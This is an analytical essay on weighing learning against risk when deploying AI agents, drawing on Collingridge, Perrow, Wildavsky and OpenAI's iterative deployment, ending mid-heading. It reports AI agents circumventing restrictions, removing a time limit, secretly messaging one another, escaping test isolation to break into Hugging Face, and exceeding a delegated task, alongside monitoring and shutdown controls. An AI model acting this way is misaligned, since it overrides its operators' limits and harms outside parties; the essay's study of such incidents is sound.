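# Experimenting with AI agents whose consequences are not yet known: how to weigh learning against risk

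## What it means to experiment with an AI agent when the outcome is unknown

An AI agent is a system built on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that plans and takes actions with software tools over many steps instead of only answering questions. Its developers can test it in a laboratory, but some of its behavior appears only when it acts on real accounts and among real people. Letting an agent act can therefore teach people how it behaves, but it may also cause harm, sometimes to people who had no part in the decision. Engineers, regulators and philosophers debated how to weigh learning against harm with nuclear reactors, chemicals and air bags long before AI agents existed.

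Suppose a small surveying firm lets an AI agent read, answer and delete mail in its shared mailbox. The office manager gives it a paragraph of instructions and returns to other work. Much of what the agent does may be useful, but nobody in the office knows what it will do when two instructions conflict, or when a stranger's message contains a line that looks like an order from the manager.

A chatbot running on the same language model could make all of the agent's mistakes in words. It could draft a tactless reply or recommend throwing away a signed contract, but a person would still have to send the reply or discard the contract. The agent can do these things itself because it has tools, which connect it to the mail program and turn its output into actions. It also has a memory, a store of notes that carries over from one task to the next, so a false note on Monday that a client has left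 can affect what it does on Thursday. It acts with delegated authority, since recipients see the office's name on a message and treat the contents as coming from the office. Because it runs unattended, an error at two in the morning can recur across a few hundred messages before anybody arrives.

Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and colleagues (2025), in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, define an agent as a system that can perceive its surroundings and change them by itself in pursuit of a goal. Pursuing a goal makes an agent useful, but it can also cause trouble. They cite an AI research assistant that was given a strict time limit and tried to rewrite the code to remove it. In a more ordinary example, a lawyer asks an assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback, and the assistant sends it beyond the in-house team. Checking with the lawyer before every step would avoid this,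 but the agent would then save the lawyer very little work.

Here, a live trial means letting an agent act on real accounts, systems or people, at any scale, to learn how it behaves. Examples include researchers giving a few agents their own email accounts for two weeks, and a company releasing an agent to a million customers and studying the logs.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

"We don't know what it will do" can describe several different conditions. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a review of a century of environmental and health hazards, distinguishes three of them. The table lists the agency's historical cases alongside the mail agent.

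| Condition | What people know | Historical case | The mail agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | The possible outcomes and their probabilities | Asbestos and lung disease, from 1965 | Suppose a long record shows that the agent misfiles one message in 500 |
| Uncertainty | The outcomes, without their probabilities | Antibiotics in animal feed and resistance in humans, from 1969 | The agent might send a client's file to the wrong address; nobody has a figure for how often |
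| Ignorance | Some outcomes have occurred to no one | CFCs and the ozone layer, before 1974 | Something absent from every list the office could draw up |

Under risk, the office can calculate its expected loss. If 10,000 messages arrive in a month, the agent misfiles about 20. If each takes ten minutes to put right, the office loses a little over three hours, which it can compare with the hours the agent saves. Under uncertainty, the office doesn't know the rate of failures such as leaked files, so it can't do this calculation. It can still ask how bad a leak would be, or how high the leak rate would have to climb before the agent stopped being worthwhile. Under ignorance, it can't even name the failure whose rate it would need to know. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. Stirling (2010), in *Keep it complex*, complains that expert advisers keep erasing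 this distinction because policy-makers prefer a single definite number.

Pure risk, where the probabilities are known, is rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) points out that the only clear examples are textbook dice and coins, and that treating a real decision this way is a simplification. The simplification is reasonable for a component with a long, well-documented history of use, but not for a new type of component whose failure rate experts have estimated. An agent's record is easily outdated. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the office has something close to a new component, and the figure of one in 500 may no longer hold.

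Some decision theorists use "ignorance" to mean only that the probabilities are unknown. Here it has a wider sense, in which some of the outcomes are also unknown. *Back to WHAT?*, an article on research ethics in the Covid-19 pandemic, uses the word in the same way. This sense allows for partial ignorance, which is the office's situation. The office has a fair idea of the misfiling, worries about leaks, and does not know what else could happen.

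In the chapter *Twelve late lessons*, the European Environment Agency distinguishes institutional ignorance, where someone in society has the relevant information but the decision-maker does not, from societal ignorance, where nobody has it. A live trial can reveal something new to society only when the ignorance is societal. If the supplier already knows that its agents obey orders hidden in incoming mail, the office can learn this by asking the supplier, without putting its clients at risk.

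People can sometimes judge how lasting a harm would be before they know what it is. The agency notes that before anyone suspected harm to the ozone layer, chemists knew enough about the persistence of CFCs to see that any problem would take many years to go away. The office can likewise recognize that permanent deletion cannot be undone, even if it cannot predict what the agent will delete. It can also look for signs of harm. The agency found that British officials handling mad cow disease cited the absence of evidence of harm while nobody was looking for any. The office would make the same mistake if it assumed the agent had done no harm without checking its sent folder.

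### Why use is an experiment

Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental if people have too little operating experience with it to readily judge its benefits and risks. By this definition, Google Glass, the camera-equipped spectacles, was experimental, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. A technology can also be experimental in some respects but not others. After more than fifty years of nuclear power, engineers know a good deal about running reactors but very little about storing waste for up to 10,000 years. A mail agent might likewise have a solid record of sorting invoices but almost none of deciding what to delete when its instructions are vague.

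Van de Poel therefore argues that introducing such a technology is a de facto social experiment, even if it is called a product launch. Surprises remain likely after every reasonable effort at prediction, and the people among whom the technology operates will experience them. He proposes running the experiment deliberately, under sixteen conditions discussed in a later section.

Laboratory work does not make the experiment unnecessary. Krohn and Weyer (1994) argue in *Society as a laboratory* that people who put a new technology to use always learn things they could not have learned otherwise. Their best example is the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in the United States, where a candle used to search for leaks started a serious fire in 1975. A major reactor safety study of 1974 had not considered that burning cable insulation, let alone a candle, could start a major accident. Analysts had left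 the candle out of their calculations rather than misjudging its probability. When engineers later ran simulation tests on the assumption that a candle might be dangerous, they found unexpected deficiencies in almost all American reactors.

Krohn and Weyer define "experiment" more strictly than van de Poel does. They require hypotheses, some arrangement for observing effects, and an organised research process, though one party need not supply all three. Without such a process, they would rather speak of "hazardous evolutionary changes". The surveyors began an experiment on Monday morning by van de Poel's definition, but by Krohn and Weyer's they did so only if somebody, perhaps the supplier, had expectations to test and was watching. Van de Poel's definition is the better guide to what the office owes its clients, who face the same surprises whether or not anyone takes notes. But the stricter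 definition reveals a weakness in any appeal to learning, because an office that switches on an agent and never checks it takes the risks of an experiment without gaining the knowledge. That is why the definition of a live trial above includes the purpose of learning.

By late 2026 the experiment in van de Poel's sense is well under way. McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), reports that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that the survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 nations in May and June, and that no more than 12 percent of respondents had reached the scaling stage in any single business function. Chatbots were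 further along, at 47 percent across the enterprise, according to ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises*. A survey by the services company Genpact found higher numbers, but broad use was also limited. In that survey, 79 percent of respondents had agents in production, and only 20 percent said their organisations used them broadly and consistently (EconoTimes, *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking*, 2026).

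Some firms have become warier about running agents unattended. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that, among companies deploying autonomous agents, the share that let them make certain changes to live systems based on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75 percent in July to 56 percent in August. Differences in who answered probably explain part of such a large drop in one month. Together, the surveys show that many organisations have adopted agents but few yet depend on them throughout their operations.

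### The control dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

The mail agent shows how one half of the trap produces the other. In the first week the office can switch the agent off and lose nothing, but it has no particular reason to, and will find one, if there is one, only through use. Over months of use, the assistant who once handled the mail moves to other duties, clients come to expect answers within minutes, and the filing rules come to exist only in the agent's memory. If somebody discovers in the second year that the agent has been deleting complaints it took for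 spam, the office has a reason to switch it off, but doing so means retraining staff, disappointing clients and reconstructing the files. Collingridge called this condition entrenchment, and he called the expense of remedying a mistaken decision its control cost. Here, the same months of use that revealed the mistake also raised the control cost.

Competition makes a technology harder to abandon. Genus and Stirling explain that once rivals all expect the same technology to dominate, they compete to perfect it and stop exploring alternatives. A surveying office that doubts its AI agent may keep it because competing surveyors have one.

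Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, trace the dilemma to assumptions about time, knowledge and power, and note that Collingridge was never very specific about what counts as early or late. The assumption about power fits software less well. A supplier can alter every copy of an agent overnight, so the agent may stay easy to change long after people adopt it, but the habits and staffing that have developed around it take longer to adjust.

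Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, tests the dilemma against some forty years of regulation and concludes that history refutes its extreme form. Industrial countries have controlled many pollutants from new technologies because the physical mechanisms of harm were familiar even when the machines were not. Aviation and nuclear power lacked that advantage, but regulators and operators still managed them because a few competent organisations ran them, with layers of backup and a widely shared sense of the danger. Parson finds control hardest where harm depends on how people respond to an innovation, and where the capabilities are diffuse and loosely defined. AI agents look like this last group. Some of their harms are familiar, such as a leaked client file, but thousands of small offices using a general-purpose assistant share few of the features that made aviation manageable.

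Collingridge recommended keeping options open and preferring choices whose mistakes are quick to find and easy to correct. Van de Poel builds on that advice when he favors introducing a technology gradually, with monitoring and correction along the way, over trying to foresee everything. For the surveyors, this might mean keeping a colleague in practice at handling the mail, at some expense, while they are unsure of the agent.

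### Four responses, and what divides people over them

An office that sees a danger in its mail agent can abstain and leave a person in charge of the mail. It can redesign the agent so that the harm becomes impossible or much rarer, for instance by removing the delete function. It can contain and monitor the agent by leaving its functions in place but confining it to one mailbox, keeping nightly backups and having somebody read the log. Or it can accept the danger and carry on. An office can combine these responses, since redesign and containment usually leave a residual risk that somebody must either accept or avoid by giving up the agent. Acceptance is conscious when someone entitled to make the decision has made it and the decision is recorded, but risks are often accepted by default because nobody decided anything.

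People who agree on all of this still choose differently, partly because they disagree about how much real use can reveal that tests would miss. Air bags, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest that it can reveal a lot. Before air bags were introduced on a mass scale around 1990, engineers ran crash tests with dummies that represented many body types, including infants and pregnant women. Air bags still injured a considerable number of people, and engineers greatly reduced the injuries by studying real accidents. Most of those injuries were minor, though, so the example does little to reassure anyone worried about severe ones.

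Whether people can undo a harm is separate from how likely it is. People can move a misfiled message back to its folder in seconds, but they can't take back a confidential valuation once a rival bidder has seen it.

The office saves time, but the harm from a leaked file may fall on someone who neither runs the agent nor uses it. Parson regards this as the usual pattern of innovation, with benefits that are immediate and private and harms that arrive late and fall on others. An office's willingness to risk its own time may not justify risking a client's divorce settlement.

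The remaining disagreement is over whether the design could remove the danger altogether. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, safety engineers prefer replacing a flammable material to keeping extinguishers nearby, because an unforeseen chain of events can still ignite the material while it is there. By the same reasoning, a mail agent that cannot delete anything is preferable. But such an agent would not clear out the clutter, and that was one reason the office wanted an agent.

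## The case for deploying agents in order to learn

Some people who take the agent's dangers seriously think the surveyors should let it handle a little real mail now, while few people depend on it, and correct what goes wrong. They think leaving the agent switched off until somebody shows that it is safe would be the wrong kind of caution. Scholars of government and technology worked out this argument decades before AI companies took it up.

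### Small steps and resilience

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) against rebuilding a whole society from a blueprint. He favored piecemeal engineering, reforming one institution at a time and aiming at the worst existing evils instead of an ideal. If a reform of health insurance fails, the damage is limited and a government can try something else. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he added that reformers must compare the results with what they expected, and must avoid changes so large and complex that nobody could tell what caused which effect. The surveyors would meet these conditions if they let the agent file invoices for a month and then checked the folders. If they handed over the mailbox, the calendar and the accounts all at once, they might see many problems without learning what caused them.

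In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the American political scientist Charles Lindblom defended making policy in small steps. He observed that competent officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, try one, and return to the problem later. He thought nobody could follow the textbook method for a complicated problem, which was to rank their values, examine every option and pick the best. He also thought small steps were safer, because an official can roughly predict their effects from similar past steps and correct a small error before it grows. This reasoning applies only as long as the next step is similar to the last one.

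Aaron Wildavsky, another American political scientist, applied trial and error to physical danger in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage, with resilience, the ability to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear. A society needs both, but he thought Americans had come to rely far too much on anticipation.

Wildavsky argued that people can imagine many more harms than will ever happen, and cannot tell in advance which ones will. If they try to prevent them all, they spend most of their effort on harms that would never have happened, and have less left for wealth, general knowledge and spare capacity, which help in almost any emergency. Prevention also blocks trials that would have taught people useful things, including how to make what they were testing safer. Wildavsky insisted that the same object usually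 brings both safety and danger. A drug that poisons some patients may cure others, so a regulator who keeps out every drug with an unknown side effect also keeps out cures.

For the surveyors, anticipation might be a forty-page list of things the agent must never do. Resilience would be nightly backups, a clerk who still knows the clients by name, and a habit of phoning when a message looks odd. The backups and the clerk would also help with a failure that wasn't on the list.

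Wildavsky preferred anticipation to trial and error where people can predict a danger and have a safe remedy, as with vaccination against a familiar disease. The philosopher Robert Goodin had written of nuclear power that learning by doing is appropriate only when errors will probably be small and people can quickly recognize and correct them. Wildavsky objected that people who allow only trials already known to be safe are demanding the knowledge that trials produce. That is a good answer to someone who wants a guarantee, but Goodin asked only for a reason to expect small errors. An office can have such a reason without knowing what the errors will be, for example if the agent can access only a folder of old newsletters.

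### Iterative deployment at OpenAI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, follows a strategy it calls iterative deployment. It releases a series of gradually more capable systems and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. The practice goes back to GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose full version the company at first withheld because it feared misuse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that this worry was misplaced but led to the strategy, which he counts among the most important things the company has figured out. At the TED conference in April 2025, he said that people learn to build safe systems by putting them into the world and getting feedback while the stakes are fairly low.

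OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, gives a longer version of the argument. The company had once expected artificial general intelligence, a system that can do all the intellectual work a person can, to arrive in a single jump. If so, developers can only practice for the one moment that matters, and they should treat current systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI later came to expect a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. In that case, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI added that observers had seen the release of ChatGPT as a setback or a learning opportunity depending on which of these futures they expected.

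Even then, OpenAI said that if a model's risks outweighed its benefits, it might confine the model to a restricted setting, offer it only to trusted users, or release tools the model had made but not the model itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, forbids deploying a model whose capability it rates "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

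In April 2026 Altman broadened the doctrine into what he called resilience, Wildavsky's word. He wrote that no laboratory can by itself protect the world against a pathogen designed with AI, so society has to build general defenses and needs time to adjust to each new level of capability. He added that iterative deployment was not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that he expected periods when developers would have to solve serious problems before going further.

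That summer, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a trial that fits the doctrine well. The company had given some of its staff a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, an office chat program, but the task's public instructions were to post on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The model followed the public instructions and spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions that should have stopped it. Earlier models had given up at that point, and OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed the problem. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions instead of single actions. When staff replayed a small set of situations in which the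 model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI restored limited access.

OpenAI takes this as support for iterative deployment, and it is fair evidence that limited use can expose what tests miss. But the trial was less limited than it looked. Although OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, several strangers had already read it and used the model's method in their own entries. The post disclosed a useful technique for training small language models, but it could have disclosed something the company badly wanted to keep private.

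A more serious failure came in July, when OpenAI's models got out of their isolated environment during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had turned down some safeguards for the tests so that it could see the full extent of the danger. Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that the company stopped some of its training in response. The halt covered reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by trial and reward, for the latest models meant for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until it had done smaller evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. OpenAI's reason, given in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, was that developing and testing models internally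 becomes riskier as they grow more capable.

Its later statements apply that idea to each stage of a model's life. In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and public release. 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and that the company will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm by itself. Twelve days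 later, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that all AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they want safeguards in place before each step up.

In 2025 OpenAI described release as the main way to learn and laboratory tests as preparation. By the end of 2026 it was treating training and staff use as hazardous experiments in their own right. It still believes that much of the evidence about an agent must come from use, but it now requires justification for each increase in a model's access. This brings OpenAI much closer to people who want safety shown first.

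### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue for resilience on different grounds in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adapt slowly to any invention, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They also think much of the danger lies outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is selling shoes or stealing passwords. Its developer therefore cannot remove that danger by testing the model alone, and mail filters and alert recipients have to provide part of the protection.

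Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend measures that would help in many possible futures, such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and money for defenses. They oppose keeping powerful models in a few hands, because everyone would then depend on those few not to fail. They also want outside institutions to do much of the learning, so their essay supports OpenAI less than it may seem to.

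The adoption surveys support their point about slow uptake, since few firms yet rely on agents throughout their operations. The break-in at Hugging Face fits that point less well, because one company's internal test harmed another company without any adoption.

### The premises

Put together, the case for early deployment rests on four claims:

1. Many harms come from the way people use an agent in a particular setting, so tests in advance will miss them.
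2. People can find these harms most cheaply while agents are weak and few.
3. Society adapts only to what it meets.
4. Delay has costs of its own, in lives and in knowledge.

All four claims are at least partly empirical. The claim about use in context is the easiest to check, because one can list the failures that appeared in use and see whether earlier tests had caught them. OpenAI's long-running model is one such case. The company also concedes in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that each of its methods, including monitoring, has blind spots.

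Some arithmetic partly supports the claim that trials can reveal faults with little harm. Suppose a mail agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person once in 2,000 messages. A trial of 6,000 messages has about a 95 percent chance of revealing the fault and would leak about three files on average. If the supplier skips the trial and sells the agent to a thousand offices that each handle 10,000 messages a month, about 5,000 files would leak in the first month. But suppose the failure is a disaster that happens once in a million messages. The trial would then need three million messages to have the same chance of revealing it, which would take one office 25 years. A small trial can find common faults with little harm, but it will usually miss rare ones, which then appear only after many people have adopted the agent. The claim also assumes that a fault looks much the same in a weak agent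 as in a strong one.

Society can sometimes adapt to a problem before it arrives, so the claim that "society adapts only to what it meets" is too strong. In the late 1990s, programmers repaired a great deal of software that would have misread the year 2000, mostly before the date arrived. They could do so because they knew exactly what would break, and Wildavsky himself favored anticipation in that situation. The claim is more plausible for harms that nobody has thought of, or for habits such as doubting a message that sounds like a colleague.

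The harm from delay depends on the agent. Going a few months without a mail agent meant some hours of filing for the surveyors. Delaying a medical tool may lead to deaths, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives new treatments and cyber defense as reasons to keep building. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI now gives the defenders of computer systems an advantage that may not last, so waiting could waste it. Delay may also slow learning, and in a model by the economist Joshua Gans, discussed later, this favors faster adoption.

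Even if all four claims are true, the argument for going ahead still needs the moral premise that the people who run a trial may expose others to its risks for the sake of what everyone learns. Popper had in mind governments that voters could dismiss, but the surveyors' clients did not elect the surveyors and may not know that the agent exists.

### Objections and replies

OpenAI sells the systems it wants to learn from, so it has a financial interest in the theory that selling them is also the safe course. That does not make the theory false, but it matters when someone has to decide on unclear evidence. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, complained that the 2025 statement inclines the company to release a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The technology site The Decoder read Altman's principles of April 2026 as also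 justifying the company's business decisions.

After the summer's incidents, Altman replied that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum". He had also argued at TED that the commercial motive helps, because nobody will use an agent that might empty their bank account. This argument is persuasive for harms that customers suffer and notice. It is weaker for harms to bystanders, such as the client whose file reaches a rival bidder, because they don't decide whether to renew the subscription.

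The safety reviews of November 2026 are a better answer to Brundage because they require favorable evidence before a model advances, but OpenAI still runs them itself. Gina Neff, who directs a center on technology and democracy at Cambridge, called the training pause "the case for safety by press release", according to the technology site tbreak, and asked whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight. OpenAI now asks for some of that oversight. It wants public institutions that can evaluate models before release, and it wants governments to set basic safeguards, learn from experience and tighten the rules later, much as Lindblom would have advised. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the company will hold back further scaling by itself if necessary but cannot solve the problem alone, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *An Alien Mind* (2026). In August, Axios'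 *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were both slowing some releases but that neither was stopping.

What a company learns may also stay inside the company. A trial is worth much less if only one firm learns from it, and a second developer may have to repeat the same dangerous trial to discover the same fault. OpenAI has promised to publish safety research, and its account of the long-running model was specific enough for others to use. After the Hugging Face break-in, two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigations. 日本時事新聞 reports that under the November policy any employee may propose an incident for disclosure, but an internal group settles disagreements, and OpenAI discloses only where it judges this possible and appropriate. Outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI leaves undisclosed.

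Lessons from weak agents may not carry over to strong ones, and OpenAI partly agrees. It wrote in 2025 that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Its own trial shows why. Earlier models had stayed within their restrictions because they gave up, so the company could learn little from their good record about what a more persistent model would do. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that businesses will not trust an agent with anything important until it has proved reliable in lesser work, and that a system which badly misreads its instructions would fail early on. This argument works for clumsiness but is weaker for a fault that appears only once an agent is skilled enough to get past an obstacle. Defenders of iterative deployment can still say that OpenAI caught the new behavior while few people had access. That is a good argument for starting each new model with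 narrow access, however well the last one behaved.

Finally, lessons make people safer only when someone acts on them. OpenAI acted on the failures of its long-running model, but the lesson seems to have spread slowly within the company. OpenAI wrote on 20 July that it had restored access several weeks earlier, so it must have seen the model get past its restrictions by about the end of June. In the first days of July, it was dealing with the consequences of other models doing much the same in the cybersecurity tests. The monitoring it had built for one group of users had not prevented an escape elsewhere.

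OpenAI can cite faster reactions since then. On 20 September, according to 日本時事新聞, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot that it should not have been able to contact. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two further barriers. Its November statement describes monitoring that calls in security staff and stops the work automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet. It also describes a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

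## The case for holding back until safety is shown

OpenAI built those controls after its agents had reached places they should not have. People who would hold agents back think the evidence and the controls should come first. In their view, a person should keep answering the surveyors' mail until the supplier shows that the mail agent is safe enough, and the surveyors can turn the agent down without proving that it is dangerous.

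### The burden of proof

V. Anantha Nageswaran, chief economic adviser to the Indian government, applies this view to AI agents in *It's time to press pause* (2026), an essay published in the newspaper Mint on 11 May. He starts from the Agents of Chaos study, described in a later section, in which researchers attacked a handful of agents for two weeks and found failures that nobody had predicted. He thinks audit logs, liability rules and permission levels are necessary, but people design them for failures they can already imagine. If nobody can list an agent's possible failures, these measures deal with only part of the danger.

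Nageswaran therefore wants long adversarial testing before anyone uses agents widely in hospitals, banks or government. Testers would attack the agents in many settings inside a sandbox, an environment cut off from real systems. The people in charge would have to commit to acting on the results, which means not deploying the technology widely in its present form if the failures proved too unpredictable, too severe and too hard to reverse. He points out that regulators don't certify an aircraft after a brief flight or approve a medicine after two weeks of trials.

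Those comparisons support caution, but not keeping a product in isolation until full release. Drug companies test a new medicine on a few volunteers and then on larger groups of patients, and test pilots fly new aircraft before passengers do. Both industries allow wider use based on evidence from narrower use. Agents of Chaos also gave its agents real email accounts, so some of the best evidence for restraint came from a small live trial.

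Nageswaran's premise also creates a problem for his remedy. If nobody can list an agent's possible failures, no amount of sandbox testing can show that none remain, so a demand for complete proof would keep every agent switched off permanently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* calls this demand a common misreading of the burden of proof. Those who propose an activity have to show that it is safe to a certain threshold, instead of opponents having to show that it is harmful. Somebody still has to choose the threshold. A commentary published by the National University of Singapore takes seriously a call by the AI company Anthropic for a pause, but asks "a pause toward what, exactly?" because the call has no exit criteria.

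To be 95 percent confident that the agent leaks fewer than one message in a million, the surveyors would need the supplier to run about three million test messages without a leak. One office could never provide that many in a reasonable time, but a supplier could run thousands of simulated mailboxes at once. At an assumed one cent per message, the test would cost $30,000. A sandbox can therefore find some rare faults that a small live trial would miss, if the simulated clients and swindlers write like real ones.

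The burden of proof also affects how much people learn. If a product counts as safe until someone shows otherwise, its maker has a reason not to look for dangers. Sachs argues in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* that shifting the burden to firms gives them a reason to research their products' dangers before harm occurs. This partly answers Wildavsky's complaint that prevention blocks learning, because a firm that needs evidence to sell its agent will pay for tests. Those tests won't reveal faults that appear only in use.

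Nageswaran also argues from his own experience that AI systems are biased toward the institutions that build them. An AI assistant he consulted kept recommending better governance and considered a halt only when he challenged it. It then said that its training data favored managing risks over restraint. This is weak evidence, since assistants often give way to a user who presses them, and their accounts of their own training are unreliable. Still, the surveyors would be unwise to rely on the supplier's chatbot when deciding whether to buy the agent.

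### Normal accidents

Nageswaran expects serious failures even if every part of a system works as intended. He takes this idea from the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. They thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Each fault was fairly ordinary, but nobody in the control room understood the combination in time.

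Perrow blamed two properties of the plant. It had complex interactions, meaning its parts affected one another in ways the operators could neither see nor expect. It was also tightly coupled, so each event quickly led to the next, with little time or slack for anyone to step in. He called accidents in such systems "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare. Good management can't fully prevent them. Operators need freedom to improvise when interactions are complex, but tight coupling requires strict procedures decided in advance, and an organisation can't easily have both. Extra safety devices may make things worse by adding parts that can interact.

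Perrow's argument applies to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He considered a university complex but loosely coupled, so its surprises seldom become disasters. He classed dams as tightly coupled but simple, and the post office as simple and loosely coupled.

A mail agent makes the surveyors' post room more complex. Suppose a stranger's message leads the agent to record in its memory, wrongly, that a client has closed her account. Later, a colleague tells the agent to clear out the files of former clients, and it deletes hers. The memory and the delete function both worked, and the colleague's instruction was sensible. But the office can make the system less tightly coupled by keeping deleted files for 30 days and holding outgoing messages for an hour, so that somebody has time to notice a mistake.

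Perrow's theory fits large networks of agents better. Nageswaran notes that agents that share memory and authority can pass on a corrupted instruction faster than people can react. He compares them to the financial system in 2008, when losses spread through connections that few people had understood. He overstates how closely that system was supervised when he says that every institution was regulated and every instrument complied with the rules. Many mortgage lenders and most trade in credit default swaps (a form of insurance against unpaid debts) received little supervision.

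The break-in at Hugging Face fits Perrow's theory only in part. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents secretly left messages for one another on message boards before they escaped, which is a complex interaction. But the commentary quotes Dean Ball, an OpenAI vice-president, as writing that the agents operated "undetected for weeks". The operators at Three Mile Island had minutes or hours to respond. If OpenAI had weeks to notice, better monitoring might have prevented the break-in.

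Perrow used the theory to argue that society should abandon some technologies and redesign others. The Foundation for American Innovation replies that society may prefer to accept an occasional accident and learn from it. Its example is the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's program that was supposed to measure the size of the early internet. A bug caused the program to overwhelm about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. Five weeks later, officials announced the first computer emergency response team.

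But Perrow did compare the danger of each technology with what would be lost by doing without it. He would have given up nuclear power but kept air travel and chemical plants and made them safer. The worm is also a favorable example, because it did modest damage and investigators could analyze its code. Even so, the wider system of response teams took about 15 years to build, and the Foundation for American Innovation warns that nobody has that long to prepare for hostile agents.

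### Weak and strong precaution

Governments have long had to decide when to act against unproven dangers. Their usual answer is the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, adopted at the 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The strong form comes from a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

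Under the weak form, a lack of proof that the agent would delete anything important wouldn't excuse the surveyors from making backups. Under the strong form, they wouldn't use the agent until its supplier had shown it was safe. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* notes that the strong form also applies to threats that are neither serious nor irreversible.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) points out that every option carries some risk, so a rule against risky options forbids "inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between". If the surveyors reject the agent, a tired clerk will go on sending files to the wrong address. Sunstein thinks people overlook such risks because they mind losses more than missed gains, and because vivid dangers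 come to mind easily. Newspapers are probably more likely to report a leak by an agent than the same leak by a clerk.

His objection works against a principle that any risk can trigger. Defenders reply that most versions require a serious threat, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. Sachs adds that the strong form shifts the burden of proof without requiring anyone to eliminate all risk. These replies show that the principle need not lead to paralysis, but anyone who applies it to the mail agent still has to consider how many files the clerk leaks.

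### Gardiner's conditions and Steel's proportionality

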